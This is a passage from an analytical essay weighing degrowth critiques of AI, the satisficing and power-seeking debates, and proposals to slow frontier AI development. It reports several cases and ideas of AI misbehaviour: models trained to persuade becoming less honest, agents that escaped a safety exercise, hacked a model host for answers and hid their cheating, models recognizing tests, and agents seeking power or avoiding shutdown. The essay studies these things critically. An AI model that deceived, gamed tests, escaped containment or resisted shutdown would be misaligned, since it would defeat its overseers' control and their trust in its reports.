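- g is the tax that companies pay to governments, minus any subsidies.

Suppose companies produce goods worth 100, pay 55 in wages and 15 to owners and lenders, lose 15 to depreciation, and pay 10 in tax. They retain 5. If they stopped paying owners and lenders, they would retain 20 and could reinvest four times as much. Cutting the wage bill by 15 would have the same effect. Pueyo asks how far these cuts could go if neither law nor technology limited them.

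Machines might replace all workers, which would make L zero. But Pueyo does not assume this, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need scarce minerals. If people remained cheaper for some tasks, their wages would fall to the minimum they needed to survive and work. AI would help push wages down. It could design advertising that made people want more and work longer to pay for it, and could lead employees to identify with their company so strongly that they accepted lower pay.

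Owners face the same pressure. If two companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital, one with no owners that reinvests everything and one that pays out 40% of its profit, the second grows by only 6% a year. After 50 years the ownerless company is more than six times as large. Pueyo concludes that companies with no effective owners, or with only other companies as owners, would outcompete the rest, and i would fall to zero. Senior managers would already have lost their jobs to better decision-makers, so economic elites would have no special protection.

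Because households would receive little or nothing, companies would produce mainly for investment by other companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this depends on what becomes abundant. If most of the growth were in virtual services while food still required scarce land, companies could outbid people for the land, and a tiny share of income would buy very little food.

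The environment would suffer too. Superintelligent engineers might use resources extremely efficiently, but companies that maximized growth would use what they saved to produce more. With enough energy they could recover minerals scattered in waste, so energy would become the main limit. Even nuclear fusion would eventually warm the planet through waste heat. In the equation, environmental damage matters only if it reduces output, so a forest that people love but no company needs has no value.

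### What the result depends on

Pueyo's conclusion requires strong competition. A single company that dominated AI would face little selection and could pay its owners whatever it liked. That requirement fits poorly with the degrowth complaint that a few companies already control the technology, although those companies still compete with one another.

Pueyo's prediction that owners would lose everything is the weakest step in the argument. A company that pays no dividends can still make its shareholders rich, because they own a growing business and can sell part of it. For owners to lose everything, they would have to lose their legal claim on the company, or ownerless rivals would have to displace it. Those rivals would be at a serious disadvantage because they could not raise money by selling shares. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm because it needed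 more capital. Superintelligent companies might need less outside money once they were established, but Pueyo does not show that they would reach that point first.

The equation also differs from the process of selection because it adds up all companies, while selection acts on each one separately. A company that halves its wages can keep selling to other companies' workers. But if every company halves its wages, household demand collapses, and F may fall too. Pueyo accepts that maximizing each company's growth might not maximize the growth of the whole economy.

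The argument also depends on governments not intervening. A state could tax the companies and distribute the money, which would make g large. Pueyo gives three reasons to doubt that such a compromise would last. Global markets already limit what governments can do, nobody knows how to write rules for every dangerous kind of software, and people who lived on these profits would be parasites in the ecological sense. Parasites in nature survive their high death rates by reproducing quickly, which shareholders could not do. The analogy is not very convincing. Pensioners draw income for decades without working, and they keep it because they vote and because courts enforce their claims. Whether the compromise lasted would depend on whether voters and courts still had power over superintelligent companies, which the analogy does not address.

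The thought experiment is best read as a description of how harm could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its company asked. It gives no probability or date for that harm.

Pueyo finds some hope in the danger to elites. If rich people understood that they too could lose everything, a few might support radical change and persuade others. Pueyo proposes changing which companies succeed. Under the economist Christian Felber's "common good balance sheet", companies would report their social and environmental performance, and independent auditors would check the reports. Companies would still compete, but customers and governments would then favor those that paid well and used few resources. Pueyo warns that this change would have to happen before a point of no return, which could come well before superintelligence.

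### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy that fails to serve human wellbeing and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does. They call this the economic alignment problem. Competition for profit and speed gives developers reasons to neglect safety. A superintelligent system that learned to pursue endless growth might also treat people as resources for its own expansion. The researchers think the risks would be much lower in an economy that aimed to provide enough for everyone within planetary boundaries.

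Their main alternative to optimizing is satisficing, which means doing well enough instead of as well as possible. They define it as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without taking any single objective to an extreme. The Doughnut would supply the thresholds. In one hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and it reduces nutrient pollution but increases water use. The Doughnut would show these gains and losses separately, while a single overall score could hide the losses.

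O'Neill and colleagues propose limiting resource use with caps on data centers' energy use, or "compute budgets". They also suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the environmental damage they cause. Unlike a cap, which fixes the quantity used and lets the price rise, a tax raises the price but leaves the quantity uncertain.

A compute budget would control resource use more reliably than capability. In O'Neill and colleagues' own data, the size of the smallest model that could score above 60% on a broad test of knowledge halved about every three months between 2022 and 2024. The estimate rests on only five models, but it suggests that developers working under a fixed budget could still build more capable systems each year.

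O'Neill and colleagues would govern AI as a global commons, with rules for data, energy and compute. They borrow the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, in which many authorities at different levels share control. Citizens' assemblies would take part along with experts. Ostrom's best-known cases were fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, whose users could watch one another more easily than anyone can watch a company training a model.

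They also examined how AI might affect work. Using data on 417 occupations, they compared each job's exposure to automation with how satisfying and meaningful workers found it. In 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. In 2023 estimates, which included language models, the relationship weakened or reversed. This is one reason they consider funding socially useful jobs instead of relying only on a universal basic income, which would replace people's pay but not their sense of purpose.

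The following table summarizes the policies that O'Neill and colleagues propose.

| Problem | Proposed policies |
|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Job guarantee, shorter working hours, basic income or universal public services |
| Inequality rises | Progressive taxes, maximum income or wealth |
| Efficiency gains lead to extra use | Resource caps, Pigouvian taxes |
| Technology companies race one another | Democratic ownership, nonprofit business models |
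| Power and exchange between countries are unequal | AI as a global commons, international development of AI, new measures of progress |
| Decisions are undemocratic | Direct and economic democracy, public deliberation, polycentric governance |
| People lose meaning and identity | Job guarantee, collective limits on consumption, identities based less on paid work |
| AI systems are misaligned | An economy aligned with wellbeing and sustainability, satisficing, tool AI before agentic AI |

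Most of these policies come from earlier degrowth research. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the eight proposals degrowth scholars cite most often all apply to AI. This may be because AI makes old economic problems worse, but a list that hardly changes for a new technology may also fail to address what is new about it. The last row has the least support from earlier post-growth work.

### From the economy's goal to the model's goal

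O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth economy would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Taken literally, this confuses the goal of an economic policy with the objective used to train a model. A government pursues growth by choosing policies that raise GDP. Developers train a language model to predict text, and then to produce answers that human raters or automated tests approve. Neither stage of training involves GDP, and a company's pursuit of profit does not necessarily become a goal of the model it builds.

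Even if developers rewarded a model for growth, it might not come to want growth. A reward is a score that developers use to adjust a model during training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that rewards change how a model behaves but do not ensure that it will try to maximize reward in new situations. The economy's goal would therefore shape the model's behavior only if developers chose a reward that reflected the goal and training on that reward led the model to pursue it, and either step can fail.

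*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides some evidence for the first step and for a harmful change in behavior. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each round, the simulated audience chose between two messages, and the model learned from the more popular one. Although El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, harmful or misleading content increased in nine of the ten comparisons between the trained and original models.

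The increases were mostly small. With one training method, the share of sales pitches by the model Qwen that misdescribed the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Its pitches beat those of the untrained version only 50.08% of the time, so the extra dishonesty brought almost no extra sales. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose more, from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but they fell in posts by the other model, Llama. The experiment shows that training for commercial success can make a model less honest, but not that the model acquires a lasting goal of selling, much less of making the economy grow.

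In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the idea that a badly chosen goal would lead to catastrophe. Money is useful for almost anything a person wants, but most people would not rob a bank, because they also care about other things. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, the model refused on moral grounds.

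This is good evidence that language models do not interpret instructions as literally as the machines in older thought experiments. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, since a model can describe good behavior without behaving that way. Thorstad also put the goal in a prompt, while O'Neill and colleagues worry about goals a model acquires during training.

Pueyo's version of the argument is the best reply to the charge of confusion, because it does not require any model to have growth as a goal. Even if each system faithfully followed its company's instructions, competition would still determine which companies, and which instructions, survived.

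Simulated markets provide a limited test of Pueyo's theory. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language models ran competing firms and undercut one another's prices until the market collapsed. Larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this. But a fairly small model that the researchers trained to stabilize the market kept prices from collapsing and even helped competitors that had not received the training. Competitive pressure can produce a result that is bad for every firm, as Pueyo fears, but developers can also train models to avoid it. The simulation left out much of a real market, including differences between products. A fuller test would also have to let successful firms reinvest and multiply over many generations, to see whether a firm that helps its rivals can itself survive.

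### Whether satisficing prevents extreme behavior

In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, an AI system that has to make as many paperclips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. A satisficer that needed only ten would seem to have no reason to do this. O'Neill and colleagues find it similarly hard to imagine such a disaster if people asked an AI system to bring humanity into the Doughnut.

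Alignment researchers have known of a problem with this idea for years. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a target. If the agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest such plan, since a maximizer will do at least as well on average and the target doesn't forbid the change.

One commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer, or committing itself to act like one, before a coin toss. Its target is nine paperclips. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and receive ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it can expect an average of only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine and receive ten, for an average of nine.

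A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the work for it. The maximizer might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had reached its target and stopped.

If the agent also had an upper limit, so that eleven paperclips counted as a failure, turning into an unlimited paperclip maker would be a bad plan. Armstrong replies that such an agent would still be a maximizer, but of a capped score. It might use enormous resources recounting its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it had the right number.

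The Doughnut is better protected than the paperclip example because it has a ceiling on resource use, which an agent that filled the Earth with machines for recounting things would exceed. The Doughnut also contains many thresholds. Armstrong points out that a designer can combine several targets into one, for example by judging each plan on the target it serves worst. But another commenter argued that the more things an agent has to protect, the harder it is to find a plan that satisfies all of them and still ruins something important. This argument is the best defense of O'Neill and colleagues' proposal, though it works only if the measurements are reliable. For example, political voice is one of the Doughnut's social needs, and an agent that controlled the surveys could report that everyone had it.

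Turner and Tadepalli offer a more general objection that does not depend on self-modification. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. For every set of preferences that ranks death highest, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's gives two others that favor survival. Most sets of preferences therefore lead the player to stay alive. The result applies to many ways of making decisions, including satisficing, because survival makes more outcomes possible that could be good enough. Similar reasoning suggests that many agents would try to avoid shutdown or gain resources.

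This objection has limits too. The proof counts possible preferences, but developers do not choose preferences at random. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not show that an agent would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) offers the most constructive answer. One of the researchers works at the Potsdam Institute, which publishes the annual assessment of planetary boundaries. The paper describes an agent that is given a range of acceptable results on several measures, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for no more than €1 each. At every step, the agent works out which totals it can still reach, chooses an action that keeps the expected totals within the range, and adjusts the range for the next step. Many actions usually qualify, so a designer can add safety rules for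 choosing among them. Such rules fill a gap in simple satisficing, which does not specify how an agent should choose between acceptable plans.

The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only for a small, finite world that the agent already understands and in which it can never return to an earlier situation. The guarantee also covers only the average outcome. An agent that must buy ten apples on average could take an even chance of buying none or twenty. This would be a serious flaw for planetary boundaries, since a year far below a limit may not make up for a disastrous year above it. A designer would need to restrict the possible outcomes as well as their average.

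Satisficing therefore removes one reason to acquire resources without limit, but it does not by itself make an agent safe. Much of the agent's safety depends on the upper limits and the rules for choosing between acceptable plans. Nobody has shown how to reliably build either into a system as complex as a frontier model.

### Tool AI and conviviality

O'Neill and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by building fewer agents. They prefer specialized tools, which they call "tool AI", to "agentic AI", which makes decisions for people. Their example of tool AI is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI", which could help researchers by explaining the world without acting in it or pursuing goals of its own.

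The obvious difficulty is that companies have a commercial reason to build agents, since an agent that books a trip saves its user more work than a tool that lists flights. A user can also turn a tool into something like an agent by writing a program that prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that competition creates the pressure to build agents and that a post-growth economy would weaken it. Regulators would still have to decide how much independence makes a tool an agent.

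The researchers' own hopes make the boundary less clear. They suggest that artificial general intelligence could help a democratic socialist society allocate resources according to need, a task critics have long considered too complex for central planners. Citizens would vote on options the system prepared. They would formally remain in charge but depend on a system that could analyze the economy far better than they could, which is close to the dependence Illich criticized in industrial tools.

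Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, shows that even a narrow tool can fail Illich's test. Meyers examined predictive maintenance, which uses machine learning and sensor data to predict when factory equipment will need repair. The system can prevent leaks and waste, and it does not have to act on its own. Meyers assessed it at each stage from raw materials to use with Vetter's Matrix of Convivial Technology, a set of questions that also covers access and adaptability.

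Predictive maintenance fell short because workers cannot easily understand or change the models, the equipment damages the environment, and the system depends on large data infrastructure that a few companies control. Meyers acknowledges that the matrix may be too strict, since smartphones and most other digital technologies would also fail parts of it. Illich did not expect every tool in a convivial society to be convivial. Meyers therefore recommends improving machine learning through open-source and explainable models, lower energy use and more recycling, community-run computing services, and workplace decisions about when to use it. Restricting AI to tools might reduce the danger of losing control of it, but would not solve the problems found with predictive maintenance.

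### Ownership and rivalry between states

O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits to end the race between companies. This conflicts with Pueyo's theory, in which companies without owners win because they can reinvest everything. If Pueyo is right, a nonprofit laboratory might expand faster than a profit-making one. If companies instead need outside investors, the nonprofit would fall behind its competitors. Either way, converting one laboratory would not end the race, but converting all of them might if their expansion were capped and their success no longer depended on being first.

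Because people other than the laboratories' workers also have a stake in superintelligence, O'Neill and colleagues consider nationalizing AI development or creating an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics.

Nationalization could worsen rivalry between states. Profit did not start the race in which the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet program had no private owners. A government that had given up GDP growth could still fear that a rival would build superintelligence first. A country that adopted degrowth alone might have even more reason to worry, because it would have fewer resources for defense. Pueyo mentions autonomous weapons as a separate problem and hopes that less competitive values would help with it, but the thought experiment includes no competing states.

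O'Neill and colleagues' best answer is the international laboratory. If the major powers shared the research and its results, each would have less reason to race the others. Ending commercial competition could also make an agreement easier, because governments would control the laboratories and face less lobbying from companies that wanted to keep building. But CERN's members do not expect particle physics to give them a decisive military advantage. With superintelligence, a country might join the shared project and keep a secret one as insurance. An agreement would need inspections and limits on national computing, and whether a country accepted them would depend more on how much it feared its rivals than on whether its economy was growing.

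## The AI safety case for slowing development

Pueyo, like O'Neill and colleagues, traces much of the danger of superintelligence to an economy organized around growth. Most safety advocates worry instead that companies are making AI more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it. Losing control of a very capable system might be impossible to undo, so they think extra time to prepare is worth large sacrifices.

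### Why safety advocates want more time

AI developers now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, recently estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

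This estimate led the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, to revise its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that all six of its forecasters now expect AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive probably in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Forecasts that move so far in three months are not precise. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have little way to check the estimate behind the forecasts.

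Methods for aligning and checking models have not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk should rise as models improve.

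A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related weaknesses in its own analysis, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

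In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

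Safety advocates fear that a still more capable system could stop people from correcting the mistake at all. This is the most speculative part of their case. The incident shows that agents will break rules to succeed at a task, but not that they want lasting power, and Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic power-seeking apply here too. But the argument does not require catastrophe to be likely, because even a small chance of an irreversible loss can justify an expensive precaution.

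Slowing AI development is useful only if people use the extra time. Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Lawmakers also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

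### Why compute attracts regulators

Governments can influence who trains frontier models by controlling exports from a handful of firms. Unlike a trained model, which a thief can copy onto a few hard drives, a data center cannot be copied. Frontier models need thousands of specialized processors, and few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially.

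Large clusters are also hard to hide. The 27 megawatts that Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B would supply more than 20,000 American homes. Regulators can estimate the compute used in a training run from

C = N × s × t

where N is the number of processors, s is the number of calculations each one actually performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. For example, 16,000 processors performing 400 trillion calculations a second for 70 days would make about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Some laws already use this measure. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

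Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time, as they would O'Neill and colleagues' compute budgets. Control over chips may not last either. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser contrasts nuclear weapons, which require rare materials, with AI data centers, which apart from advanced chips need only common things such as land, electricity and cooling. Purser thinks the United States still has considerable power over the chip supply, but that long-term export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips and use them more efficiently.

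*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regulating how companies use compute instead of how much they have. Each company would regularly disclose the share of its compute used for each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. Regulators would cap the share used to make models more capable. The company could keep all its processors running by moving them to serving customers and safety research, so this kind of slowdown would not necessarily save any electricity.

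### Limits on training, ability and chips

The best-known early proposal was a pause in training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to force them to stop if they did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company a few months later.

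The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition would have no set end date and would leave developers free to train less capable systems.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to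 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries. Sanders's earlier, less direct bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt data center construction until Congress passed AI safety laws.

The hard part of any such ban is defining what it covers. One of the bill's definitions includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than outperforming humans at nearly everything, and some current models may already meet it. The other definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability regulators could not test directly. A developer may also not know what a model can do until it is trained. Limits on compute avoid this problem because a regulator can apply them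 before training begins.

An international treaty would extend such limits to rival countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for decades, has drafted one that would gather AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict the size of training runs. Inspectors could then check that nobody was secretly training a larger model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favors an American pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for such an agreement. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. A related AI Futures Project plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

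### Licensing and voluntary pacing

Under a licensing system, developers would need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, much as drug companies do before selling a medicine. But a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and safety advocates consider automated AI research one of the most dangerous uses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wants governments to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Lifland agrees but warns that many decisions would be disputed, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

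Voluntary pacing limits how fast companies improve their models. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary, but did not commit their employers to slowing down.

Amodei's main proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Governments would eventually require this of every frontier company. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

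OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to push perplexity below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but argues that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable.

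### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

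Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff, with help from existing models, can keep looking for better methods during the delay and apply them when pretraining begins.

The AI Futures Project gives longer estimates for other measures. It assumes that companies apply each measure continuously, whereas Anthropic delayed only one pretraining run.

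| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
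| 15% cap on the share of compute used to improve capabilities | The "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI makes progress accelerate sharply | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model during each wait, and that it is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the delay of a year or two he wants. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm that group's figures. The exact numbers are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because the measures that restrict everyday research delay progress more than the one that postpones a single training run.

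A delay of a few days could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to protect the model from theft. The delay also gives the company practice at holding back. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and compute for later stages of training anyway.

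Anthropic's other decisions give reasons for doubt. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays complaints from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin about, among other things, $500 billion in compute deals and the removal of a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, that the company needed flexibility, and that it had made other costly decisions for safety.

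### Rivals and stored-up progress

Safety advocates disagree about whether a slowdown can work if rivals keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem like the one that may keep companies building data centers. Someone who trusts their own company more than its competitors may also think that stopping alone would be reckless. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with invented odds. If AI had an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and 60% in a competitor's, Anthropic's withdrawal from the race would make a good outcome less likely.

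This is an argument against a company stopping alone, but not against rules that bind every company. Such rules could still let China catch up, since Chinese models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and less advanced algorithms to steal. But this would slow only the Chinese progress that depends on American work, so the gap would probably still narrow. Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls and rejects a full pause. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead could last, and so considers an international agreement necessary.

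Progress could also rebound when a pause ended. If companies kept doubling their compute every six months, the rate O'Neill and colleagues report for frontier models, they would have four times as much compute after a one-year ban on large training runs, along with a year of improvements to their algorithms. The first models trained after the ban might then be much more capable than the last ones before it, and that jump could be more dangerous than steady progress.

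Regulators could reduce this rebound by limiting research compute as well as large training runs, and by lifting the limits gradually. People would still have ideas, but developers usually need compute to find out which ones work. Even if developers caught up quickly after a pause, safety researchers would have had more time with existing models. Their findings would be less useful, though, if the next models behaved very differently. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

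In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees more fundamentally with Amodei, who believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks good safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems but that Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, even a long delay would help only if researchers used it to find better methods.

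### The cost of delaying benefits

Any effective delay will also postpone some of AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and to greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who die during a slowdown could miss everything AI might have done for them, even if later generations were safer.

Safety advocates can accept this loss if delay reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. Suppose that AI's benefits would arrive evenly over the next 100 years and that a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay would lose 1% of the benefits, so it would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point to be worthwhile. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by roughly ten points. Someone who put the total risk at 3% could therefore support a one-year delay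 but not a ten-year one. This calculation leaves out the lives a catastrophe would take, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the special claims of people who are ill now, which would weaken it.

Companies could also keep many of AI's benefits during a slowdown. Larsen and Dean's cap would let them use existing models for medical research and to serve more customers. A ban on superintelligence would allow narrower systems to improve.

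Many safety advocates want these benefits as much as the industry does. Amodei hopes for "a world of abundance", and the 2025 statement on superintelligence began with the claim that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The employees' statement, as quoted by Reece (2026), describes buying time as potentially necessary "to realize AI's potential". For people with this view, proof that very capable AI was safe would remove the main reason to slow development, however much the economy then grew.

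## The case for continuing to build

Most safety advocates would accept some delay to AI's benefits. Supporters of expansion would not, and many of them think restricting data centers would do little good even for the people who demand the restrictions. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting large new data centers for a year, the first statewide moratorium in the United States. Free-market think tanks attacked the order, but some socialists had already opposed moratoria that spring, and some of the most detailed arguments come from a writer who wants a faster shift to clean energy.

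### Data centers and steelworks

Andy Masley's *Other large industries show how impoverished the data center debate is* compares data centers with Gwangyang Steel Works in South Korea, one of the two largest steel mills in the world. In 2024 the mill consumed about 9.8 billion gallons of water, half as much as all American data centers consumed onsite. In 2022 it emitted about 30 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, 4% of South Korea's total. It also releases about 30,000 tonnes of dust and other air pollutants a year. A journalist could use these figures to make the mill sound monstrous, but they leave out the steel's uses, including renewable energy equipment.

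Masley suspects that many opponents of data centers apply a rule they would never apply to steel: no new industry may add emissions until the world has dealt with climate change. He would instead ask whether people nearby notice the industry much, whether it runs on electricity, which clean power can eventually supply, and whether it helps pay for a better grid. He also would not penalize an industry for doing in one building what nobody would mind millions of people doing at home. He thinks AI data centers mostly do well on these tests, though he calls their overall effect on the grid an open question.

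In *Do data centers only seem bad for the climate because we can see them?*, Masley illustrates the point about size by imagining a "national microwave", a single building that heats all the food Americans now microwave at home. It would use about 25 gigawatt-hours a day, as much as Seattle, and people would probably want to close it. If they used ovens instead, emissions from heating food would rise about tenfold. By his figures, data centers, which run the whole internet, used 1.5% of the world's electricity and caused 0.48% of its emissions in 2024.

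The analogy works well for internet services that people already used, but less well for AI, because frontier model training didn't move to data centers from home computers. Much of the new computing would not happen without the new data centers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra electricity is worth using.

Masley would mostly leave that judgment to prices, corrected by a carbon tax. O'Neill and colleagues also want to tax environmental damage, so the two sides are closer here than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether a tax is enough. Masley doubts that local officials can predict which industries the world will need. Degrowth writers answer that prices reflect what people can pay, so an advertiser can outbid a clinic. The caps and democratic planning they prefer would allow a community to approve a steelworks and refuse a data center for advertising.

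### Macdonald's conditions for a moratorium

In *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?*, an essay in an undergraduate ethics journal at Washington and Lee University, Eben Macdonald (2026) turns the argument about proportion into a formal test. He isolates the environmental case by assuming that AI's promised benefits will arrive and that most other fears about it are unfounded. He notes that Sanders, in a widely shared video calling for a pause, talked about jobs and inequality but not the environment.

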